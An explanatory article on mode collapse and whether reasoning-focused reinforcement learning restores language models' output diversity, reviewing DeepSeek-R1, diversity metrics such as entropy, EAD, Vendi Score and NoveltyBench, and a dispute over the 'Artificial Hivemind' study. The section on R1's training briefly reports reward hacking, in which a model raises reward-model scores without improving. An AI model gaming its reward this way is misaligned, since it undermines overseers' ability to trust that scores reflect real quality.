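# Does reinforcement learning on reasoning restore the output diversity that language models lose in training?

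## What does it mean for a language model to lose diversity, and why might reasoning training bring it back?

A language model's output diversity is how much its answers differ when it receives the same prompt many times. A model trained only to predict text varies a great deal. Chat assistants built from such models vary far less, and tend to give the same few answers when asked for a joke, a poem or a random number. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some early users of the resulting "reasoning models" found their writing fresher than they expected, which raised the possibility that reasoning training restores variety that earlier training had removed.

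### Answers as a probability distribution

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each prompt determines a distribution over complete answers. A model loses diversity when that distribution becomes concentrated on a few answers.

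The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, a setting that the user picks. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Raising the temperature mostly doesn't cure sameness, because a temperature high enough to make the output varied also makes much of it nonsense. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model has to name a fruit, and gives "apple" a probability of 99%, ten other fruits 0.1% each, and each of 50,000 irrelevant tokens about one in a billion. At a temperature of 1.4, "apple" still has 92%. At 1.9 it drops to 46%, but the other ten fruits together have only 12%, while the irrelevant tokens together have 42%.

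Developers train an assistant in stages. They start with a base model, trained only to predict the next token of web pages, books and similar text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or write more questions, since its training text contains both patterns. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example answers written by people or other models. In preference tuning, they train it to favour answers that raters prefer. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then raise the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without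 a separate reward model.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. Their training also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Mathematics and code suit RLVR because they "give unambiguous rewards" (RLHF Book, *Lecture 5*).

Developers intend some of the narrowing. A model asked for the capital of France should always give the same answer, and Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* points out that part of any measured drop in variety is just bad outputs disappearing. The unwelcome part is mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on a few answers when many would be equally acceptable. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that tended to make the same few pictures.

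Mode collapse is easy to confuse with *model* collapse, in which successive models deteriorate because they learn from text that earlier models wrote. Mode collapse can result from a single round of post-training, without any such recycling. In practice, though, the two can overlap. *Generative AI mode collapse*, on the essayist Gwern's website, argues that people now use ChatGPT's text so widely that even models without RLHF imitate its style. Consistent with this, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that the web pages in its base model's training data included a significant number of answers by OpenAI's models. A recent base model may therefore be a slightly contaminated standard for undamaged diversity.

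### How the narrowing came to light

The post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, November 2022) made "mode collapse" a common phrase for language models. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Janus asked both models odd questions, such as "are bugs real?". text-davinci-002 gave nearly identical replies from one sample to the next, repeatedly answering that there is no one answer. Most tokens in its replies had very high probability, frequently above 99%. When Janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same closing sentence about it being up to the individual.

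The better-known example is random numbers. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the tuned model gave its top choice between about 10% and about 70% of the probability, and when the prompt described a fair die, it leaned towards the highest face. It is hard to see why any rater would have rewarded 97, so the narrowing had apparently spread to prompts where nobody intended it. Much as in the fruit example, raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and raising it to 1.9 soon produced incoherent text.

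OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, although the post's original title attributed the habit to it. Janus corrected this within two weeks in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A commenter there pointed to OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had told another commenter that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the habit arose in the fine-tuning or was picked up from the outputs of an earlier model with a different training history.

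A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), ran the integer prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI *had* trained with RLHF, and the model did not show the earlier preference for 97. Over several prompts, the follow-up found no consistent ordering of the models by entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It suggested the KL penalty as a possible reason, because the penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point during RLHF, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

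One commenter was unconvinced, having found text-davinci-003 the most monotonous of the models at poetry. The commenter objected that next-token entropy can stay high while whole texts converge. An anecdote from Paul Christiano in Janus's post illustrates this. OpenAI had over-trained a model to write positive text, and its stories all ended up at a wedding party. Each story could get there differently, so a graph of next-token probabilities might look normal.

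The general pattern has held up despite the confusion over its cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) treats it as established that models give more uniform outputs after post-training than their base versions do, in tasks including summarisation and reasoning. Identifying the stage responsible is harder because it requires checkpoints, copies of one model saved before and after each stage, which Janus did not have.

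### Why reasoning training might help

The cleanest case to think with is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company took a base model and applied RLVR directly, with no SFT or preference tuning first, a recipe now known as RL-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each one for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The training then compared every answer with its own group:

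$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The reward of answer $i$ is $r_i$, and its advantage, $A_i$, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward in RLVR depends on whether the final answer matches the key, not on how the preceding text is phrased, so it has no built-in bias towards typical prose. Preference tuning can introduce this bias because a rater who compares two poems may well pick the more familiar-sounding one, and the model learns that taste. This difference explains why reasoning training might avoid one kind of damage to diversity, but not how it could undo damage that SFT or preference tuning has already done.

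The formula gives a stronger argument. If all 16 answers are identical, they all get the same reward, every $r_i$ equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. On a hard problem it learns only when some attempts succeed and others fail, so it has to make different attempts. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human solutions would limit exploration. During training, R1-Zero began to try alternative approaches within a single response and to recheck its own steps.

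Exploration within a single response does not guarantee variety across responses. Sixteen long explorations can all reach the same answer, and a user who reads only the final answers would see no variety. The same formula also works against variety once an attempt succeeds, because it raises that attempt's probability at the expense of the others. On reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, falls during SFT and does not recover with reinforcement learning.

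The argument that survives this best concerns the chain of thought itself. Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for a chain of reasoning and $a$ for the final answer. Then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid c, x)$$

Without a chain of thought, the fruit-naming model's answers can vary only at the word that names the fruit, where "apple" has 99% of the probability. With a chain, the model can list apple, pear, quince and medlar, note that apple is the obvious choice, and pick something else. Small random differences early in the chain carry through to the answer. Even if each chain makes one answer almost certain, the answers can still vary widely, because different chains can lead to different fruits. On this view, reasoning training could help by teaching the model to use the space before the answer, without making its underlying preferences more even. This would not work if every chain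 led to the same fruit, even a less obvious one like quince.

### What the early remarks on DeepSeek-R1 can support

DeepSeek released R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, in January 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions to its fiction in *On DeepSeek's r1*. One user called it "pretty much 'AGI-level' at writing fiction". Another disliked the stories but thought them far better than any other model's. A third described R1 as "Base Models 2.0", closer to a raw model in its strangeness than to the usual assistant. Eliezer Yudkowsky found the fiction unreadable, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was "still slop".

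Later readers could say what bothered them. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026) reports the blogger Nostalgebraist's view that R1 crams its stories with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases meant to dazzle immediately. If it does this in story after story, R1 also has a default style, but a different one from ChatGPT's. Nearly all of these remarks are about how a story reads, so they are weak evidence of how much a hundred stories from one prompt would differ.

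A rival explanation for any freshness R1 had is that DeepSeek applied less preference tuning than usual. The training recipe makes this plausible. DeepSeek started with a small round of SFT, followed by a long stage of RLVR and a second round of SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts that second round at roughly 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning. A final reinforcement learning stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get higher scores from the reward model without getting better.

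R1-Zero is a problem for the view that the reasoning stage deserves the credit. Its training was the most purely focused on reasoning, yet DeepSeek says it was weak at writing. The company attributes R1's writing ability to the second round of SFT, which drew its non-reasoning examples from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary assistant. But a model can write badly and still produce varied output, and 400 steps of preference tuning is "light" only by comparison with other developers' recipes, which the paper does not give. Reasoning training, brief preference tuning and good writing examples would each explain the remarks about R1 roughly equally well.

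### Three claims that can come apart

The claim that reasoning training restores diversity might mean that a model's answers vary more when nobody asks for variety, that the model can randomise when told to, or that its work is more creative. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Janus's tests of text-davinci-002 show that a model can lack variety unprompted but still randomise on request. The model gave its stock reply about bugs again and again. But when Janus had it simulate a Python interpreter running a random-number command, its probabilities were relatively flat, even flatter than davinci's. This depended on the prompt, as the same code worked much less well inside a chat format. Creativity is distinct from both kinds of variety. A model could write the same admirable story a thousand times, and a list of random digits has no literary merit even though it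 is as varied as text can be.

Unprompted variety matters most for repeated sampling, where a user draws many answers to a hard problem and keeps the best. If each draw has an independent 10% chance of being right, twenty draws will include a correct answer 88% of the time. If the model gives the same answer twenty times, the chance stays at 10%. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* treats diversity as essential to repeated sampling, and finds that rewarding only correct final answers reduces it. Randomising on request matters to researchers who want a model to stand in for a varied population, for example in a simulated survey. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists this among the uses that suffer when diversity is lost. Novelists and poets care about the quality of the work, and also about whether other writers are getting the same plot.

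Losing diversity also narrows the range of views that users see. When many people ask the same assistant the same contested question, a model with a collapsed output distribution gives them all the same reply. That reply need not sound dogmatic. In the case of the bugs, it was a stock paragraph about how everyone must decide for themselves.

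## How is output diversity measured, and what can mislead the measurement?

Studies of diversity differ in which answers they compare. Most sample one model many times on the same prompt and measure how much the answers differ, which is called within-prompt diversity. When it is low, a user may get the same joke in a new chat as in the last one. Diversity across prompts is how much a model's answers to different prompts differ. It was low in OpenAI's over-trained model, whose stories all ended at a wedding party. Homogeneity across models is how similar different models' answers to the same prompt are.

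Outputs can vary within a prompt, across prompts, or between models, and one kind of diversity can be present without another. A model that always recites one poem about frogs and another about snow has no variety within a prompt but some across prompts. Two models that each always give the same answer to a prompt can still differ from each other. If a tester pools the answers to a hundred prompts and computes a single score, that score will mostly reflect how different the prompts were. For this reason, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* computes each score separately for every prompt and then averages the results.

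The tester also has to decide what counts as a difference. Fifty rewordings of text-davinci-002's reply about bugs would differ in wording but not in meaning. Even among answers with different meanings, diversity has several components. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates variety (how many kinds of answer appear), balance (how evenly the answers are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). A model that names apple 98 times, pear once and quince once has three kinds of answer, poor balance and low disparity, because the fruits are similar.

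### When the possible answers can be listed

If a tester can list the possible answers and estimate the probability $p_i$ of each, the standard measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy $H$ is easier to interpret as $e^H$, the effective number of answers. For a model that outputs each integer from 1 to 100 equally often, $e^H$ is 100. If the model instead outputs 97 half the time and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 99 integers, $e^H$ is 19.9.

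Total variation distance measures how far a distribution is from a target. When the target is an even spread over $n$ answers, the formula is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

The result is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. It is 0 for the even model, 0.49 for the model that favours 97, and 0.99 for a model that always gives the same number. An even spread is clearly the right target for a random integer but much less clearly right for "name a fruit", where entropy is useful because it needs no target. For multiple-choice questions, some researchers report the surprisal of an option, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model picks it. Surprisal is large for options the model rarely picks.

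### Scoring free text

Open-ended prompts have too many possible outputs to list, so diversity measures use a sample. The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. The older Distinct score is the number of different n-grams, $N$, divided by the total number, $C$. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that this ratio drops as texts get longer, even when the words come from the same distribution, because longer texts repeat more words.

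The effect is large. Suppose that a program draws tokens evenly at random from a vocabulary of 30,522. A hundred ten-token jokes would contain 1,000 tokens, about 984 of them different, for a score of 0.98. A hundred stories of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 29,400 different tokens out of 100,000, for a score of 0.29. Liu and colleagues' correction, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), divides $N$ by the number of different tokens that such even draws would produce from a vocabulary of size $V$:

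$$EAD = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Both the jokes and the stories now score about 1. When crowdworkers rated the diversity of ten dialogue systems, EAD matched their ratings better than the old score did. The rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another, though these figures are rough because there were only ten systems. The correction can fail, as it did on Twitter text, where Liu and colleagues found that EAD still declined with length.

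To get at meaning, most researchers use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a similarity score. For $K$ answers, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of answers $i$ and $j$, the mean pairwise distance is

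$$D = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

Diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applied both kinds of measure to Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, while mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning model was apparently telling more similar stories in more varied words. Base models also often repeat themselves within a single answer, which lowers EAD, so part of the rise may come from less repetition. Anyone who only counted n-grams would have concluded that post-training had made the stories more diverse.

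Embedding distance can miss disagreement, because two answers on opposite sides of a question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and so may get similar vectors. The Olmo study therefore also used a classifier that predicts whether one text implies or contradicts another. On prompts about contested values, the embedding distance between the reasoning model's answers was 78% lower than between the base model's, yet the reasoning model's answers still contradicted one another more than they implied one another. The study could not determine whether these contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

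### The Vendi Score

Mean pairwise distance is hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious what a distance of 0.2 amounts to. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that is in units of answers. The tester puts the similarity of every pair of answers into an $n \times n$ matrix $S$, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $S/n$. These always add up to 1, so they can go into the entropy formula as if they were probabilities:

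$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Take four answers, three identical and one unrelated to the rest:

$$\frac{S}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the vector $(1,1,1,0)$ gives 0.75 times the same vector, and multiplying it by $(0,0,0,1)$ gives 0.25 times that vector. The eigenvalues are therefore 0.75, 0.25 and two zeros. The score is $\exp(-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25)$, or about 1.75. Two different answers, each appearing twice, would score exactly 2, so this uneven sample counts as slightly less than two different answers.

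When every pair is either identical or unrelated, as here, the Vendi Score equals the $e^H$ of the groups. It also keeps growing where mean distance levels off. If the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of answer rises from ten to twenty, the Vendi Score goes from 10 to 20, but the chance that two random draws differ rises only from 90% to 95%.

In real text, though, unrelated answers seldom have a similarity of 0, so the score is usually not a literal count. The Olmo study reports a Vendi Score of 6.9 for the base model's sixteen stories per prompt, which does not mean that there were seven plots. Even sixteen stories with different plots would score only 7.9 if every pair were 0.54 apart, the average distance reported for that model. The study computes its Vendi Scores and mean distances from the same similarities, so the two measures are bound to agree to some extent and do not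 confirm each other.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose true order of diversity they had fixed in advance. Each collection had 10,000 items, either simulated points or sentences from Wikipedia, and the collections differed only in variety, balance or disparity. Mean pairwise distance's average rank correlation with the true order was about half as high on the Wikipedia sentences as on the simulated data. The Vendi Score's correlation averaged 0.77, and that of Graph Entropy, the best measure, averaged 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. That advice may be too strong for studies of language model output, which typically compare a few dozen long answers rather than thousands of single sentences. The ranking of measures also changed with the embedding model. For example, mean pairwise distance tracked balance poorly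 with one model and well with another.

Embeddings can reflect format and length as well as content. Two answers that recommend the same car may get quite different vectors if one is a bulleted list and the other a paragraph. Conversely, an assistant that uses the same headings in every answer may look more repetitive than its ideas are. Su and colleagues show an extreme case in which an embedding model built to capture style could not rank collections by semantic diversity. The Olmo study checked length and reports that it does not explain which models scored as more diverse. Researchers also dispute how similar two vectors must be before their texts count as the same answer.

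### NoveltyBench

A more direct approach is to group answers that a user would regard as the same. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,100 prompts to which different people would give different answers. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. They took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to select prompts with many valid answers.

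The test treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgement. The program sorts a model's answers one at a time, comparing each with a random member of each existing class in turn. It puts the answer into the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The number of classes among $k$ answers is $\text{distinct}_k$.

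A second score, $\text{utility}_k$, brings in quality. It assumes a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability $p = 0.8$ and otherwise leaves. An answer equivalent to an earlier one is worth nothing to this user. If $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, then

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{w_1\,\text{new}_1\,u_1 + \dots + w_k\,\text{new}_k\,u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}$$

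where $\text{new}_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new class and 0 if it does not, and the weight $w_i = p^{i-1}$ is the probability that the user gets as far as answer $i$. Because of the division by the total weight, ten different, perfect answers score 10. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. Ten different but mediocre answers, each rated 5, would score 5.

The researchers drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 chat models. The results for seven of them give the range:

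| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sampled replies, while eight of the researchers named eight different cars. Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones from the same family, most clearly in Gemma 2, although GPT-4o gave slightly more than GPT-4o mini. The second score, utility, is needed because a model can give many distinct answers and still score poorly on it. The smallest Llama had the most distinct answers of all 20 models but below-average utility.

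Telling three of the models to be original made little difference. Asking each for a different answer while its earlier ones were still in the conversation raised its diversity to about the level of the eight people. So the low scores reflect what the models do when nobody asks for variety, and are weak evidence of the range of answers they can produce. The scores also compare each model with a group of people. One person asked about cars ten times would probably repeat the same answer, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a model should behave like one consistent person or like a crowd.

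The sorting step is the weakest part of the method. The classifier's reported accuracy on 100 held-out pairs is 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. Errors add up because each new answer goes through several comparisons. If the classifier got a fifth of all comparisons wrong, independently of each other, ten equivalent answers would form about 2 classes on average, and ten completely different ones about 5.5. The real errors can't follow quite this pattern, since three models scored below 2 and the smallest Llama scored 6.74. But the example suggests that small gaps between models mean little, and that the true range of diversity may be wider than the scores imply.

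NoveltyBench originally tested 20 models, none of which were base models or reasoning models, so its published table cannot show whether reasoning training restores diversity. The procedure would work equally well on both types of model.

### Variety among the good answers

A base model may look varied partly because it makes many different mistakes. In another invented example, a tester asks a base model and an assistant, twenty times each, to name a chemical element that is a gas at room temperature. The base model gives twenty different answers, only four of them right. The assistant names five gases, four times each, and is always right.

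| Measure | Base model | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different answers | 20 | 5 |
| Share of pairs that differ, correct answers only | 100% | 84% |
| Different correct answers, per answer sampled | 0.20 | 0.25 |

By the raw count, the base model is four times as varied. Quality-filtered diversity excludes the mistakes, but there are two ways to calculate it, and here they rank the models differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* computes the mean pairwise distance once over all answers and once over only the correct ones, and attributes the difference to the variety of the errors. This method measures how much the model's correct answers vary. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of different valid answers by the number of samples. This suits a user who wants as many usable ideas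 as possible from a fixed number of attempts.

Shypula and colleagues tried this on code, which a computer can check. They gave models 108 descriptions of an input format and let them write any program that would process it. A program was valid if it ran on all the test inputs without an error and returned something, which is a low bar. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs. In one comparison, the base model scored as the most diverse on an embedding measure even though very few of its programs were valid. Once validity counted, preference-tuned models scored higher than both base models and models with SFT alone. Among the valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models were less diverse, but they produced so many more valid programs that they still scored higher overall.

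Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise diversity score for code. As printed, the formula gives a distance of 1 to any pair of one valid and one invalid program. A model that wrote the same working program ten times and failed ten times would therefore score 0.53, while a model that wrote that program all twenty times would score 0. The second model is no less diverse in any sense a user would care about, since both models produced only one distinct working program.

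In mathematics, researchers often use pass@$k$ instead, which rewards variety only indirectly.

### Language models as judges

No program can check whether a story is good or whether two stories share an idea, so researchers usually have another language model judge. Shypula and colleagues did this for their creative writing prompts, but noted that relatively little work has examined how reliably language models judge diversity.

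Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked their judges more thoroughly than most in *CreativityPrism*, a benchmark of creativity. They first measured whether people agree with each other, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They kept only measures with a kappa of at least 0.4, and these ranged from 0.40 to 0.66. The judge model then had to match the other annotators at least about as well as a typical human annotator did, and every judge they kept passed. However, this test is not demanding where people agree only moderately. When the default judge failed on a measure, they tried another, which makes the eventual pass less impressive. They acknowledge that their samples were small and that the annotators they recruited were computer scientists.

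NoveltyBench's $\text{utility}_k$ score uses quality ratings from a reward model, the same type of model that developers use in preference tuning. If reward models give higher scores to familiar-sounding answers, $\text{utility}_k$ may undervalue the unusual answers that a diversity test is meant to find.

### Sampling settings

Diversity scores from different studies are often not comparable because the studies used different sampling settings. NoveltyBench used a temperature of 1, which Zhang and colleagues call the best case for diversity, since most providers' defaults are more restrictive. Hou and colleagues used 0.75 for most tasks. The Olmo study used 0.6 and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 95%. In the earlier fruit example, where "apple" had 99%, this setting would remove every other fruit.

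Sampling every model at the same low temperature can still bias a comparison of their diversity, because it exaggerates the gap between a model with a flat distribution and one with a mild preference. An even split between two answers stays even at any temperature, but a 70–30 split at temperature 1 becomes roughly 80–20 at 0.6.

When a model runs on a provider's servers, the tester may not control the temperature. The provider can accept a temperature value and ignore it, so two models supposedly tested at the same temperature may have run at different ones. To check for this, the tester can send one prompt many times at a temperature near 0 and again at 1. If the answers are just as varied at the low setting, the setting probably has no effect.

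### Small samples

Even a flawless random generator looks biased if the tester draws too few numbers. Suppose that a generator picks evenly from 1 to 100, and a tester draws 100 numbers and computes the total variation distance from the observed frequencies. Any number that came up at least once has a frequency of at least 1/100, so only the missing numbers fall short of their fair share, each by exactly 1/100. The distance therefore equals the fraction of numbers that never appeared. Each number is missing with probability $0.99^{100}$, so

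$$E[TV] = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A distance of 0.37 from 100 draws is therefore not evidence of bias. The expected distance for the same perfect generator drops to about 0.12 with 1,000 draws and about 0.04 with 10,000.

The error also shrinks real differences. The model that says 97 half the time has a true distance of 0.49, which is also the true gap between it and the perfect generator. With 100 draws from each, the model's measured distance would be about 0.60 on average, and the measured gap would be only 0.23. Entropy comes out too low instead of too high, so 100 draws from the perfect generator give an effective number of about 57, where the true figure is 100. A tester can draw more numbers, or simulate a perfect generator with the same number of draws and compare the model against that. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can read off the probability of every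 number without sampling.

The Vendi Score has the same bias, and it can never exceed the number of answers in the sample. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in its underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. The bias can distort comparisons after quality filtering, which leaves a weak model with fewer answers than a strong one. In the Olmo study, about 8.5 of every 16 answers from the base model were correct, and those correct answers had a Vendi Score of 1.7. The finished models scored between 1.3 and 1.6, and on grade-school mathematics about 15 of their 16 answers were correct. The smaller sample would tend to lower the base model's score, so its lead in diversity among correct answers is probably somewhat larger than these scores show.

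## How strong is the evidence that assistant models all give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known case for sameness, argues that assistants repeat themselves and also converge on one another's answers. If this is right, a user who is tired of one assistant's stories would gain little by switching to another. A critique from September 2026 disputes how strongly the paper's numbers support its claims. Studies with simpler tests have since found strong agreement between models on one-word answers, but how much they agree in longer text is still uncertain.

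### The Artificial Hivemind experiment

To collect questions that people really ask chatbots, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 messages to GPT-4 from WildChat, a set of real conversations, and had GPT-4o pick out the ones with many acceptable answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 queries. About 58% ask for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming. The main tests used 100 of these queries. Each of 25 models answered every query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 with top-p sampling at 0.9.

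For each model and query, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

The most quoted example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

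They also examined the models that developers use to score answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers, then compared these with the scores of reward models and language model judges. The scores matched human opinion less closely among answers that people liked about equally and where people disagreed. This matters for training because a reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher will push a model towards that one.

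Some of this drop is a statistical effect, though. Any imperfect rater correlates less well with people once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are removed, and an average of conflicting opinions is a noisier target. Preference tuning could cause the sameness in this way only if reward models give higher scores to the most common answer, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test.

### One metaphor instead of two

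In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. They found that a two-dimensional plot keeps only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, so it can make many groups look like two. Three clustering methods that used the full embeddings all found more than two groups.

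For their most direct check, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each of 750 answers compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These add up to more than 100% because some answers listed several metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of their models. Weaving appeared in only 3.3%, behind a thief at 4.5%.

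The two-cluster description was wrong, but a user who asks for a metaphor about time will still very probably get a river. Among the 617 answers in the new sample that used only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

Time was also the topic on which individual models varied least, out of the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues had fixed in advance. The example therefore exaggerates how repetitive models are on other topics, such as love, travel or food.

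### How similar are two different ideas?

The more important dispute is over the 0.8 threshold. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with the similarity between answers to *different* queries, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same query, even two by different people, would easily exceed that range because they share a subject, a vocabulary and usually a format.

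It is fairer to compare answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 by the first method, with about 32% of pairs above 0.8, and 0.70 by the second, with about 20% above 0.8. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

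An effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs were above 0.8 even with min-p sampling, a method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The figures also imply a minimum for how often answers share an idea. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that do, and suppose that every one of those pairs is above 0.8. Then

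$$0.612 = s + (1-s)\times 0.32$$

which gives $s = 0.43$. With 20% in place of 32%, $s$ is about 0.5. If some pairs with a shared idea fall below 0.8, the true share must be higher still.

This estimate is rough because it depends on the 61.2% figure. Jiang and colleagues call it a share of response pairs, but in their corresponding analysis of ordinary sampling they counted queries by the *average* similarity of their responses. If they did the same here, the figure isn't comparable with a share of individual pairs.

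Another of their statistics is just as hard to interpret. They pooled the 1,250 answers to each query, took the 50 most similar, and found that about eight models had written them. If each model kept to its own kind of answer, the number would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to 1, and nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

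The main gap in both studies is that they have no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that favour this metaphor may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from crowdworkers but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

The version of *Artificial Hivemind* available in October 2026 is worded more cautiously than the one its critics quote. It describes the two groups as "visually prominent regions" of a plot, and says that the comparison with other queries is "not a matched baseline". It is unclear when Jiang and colleagues changed the wording, or whether they did so because of the critique.

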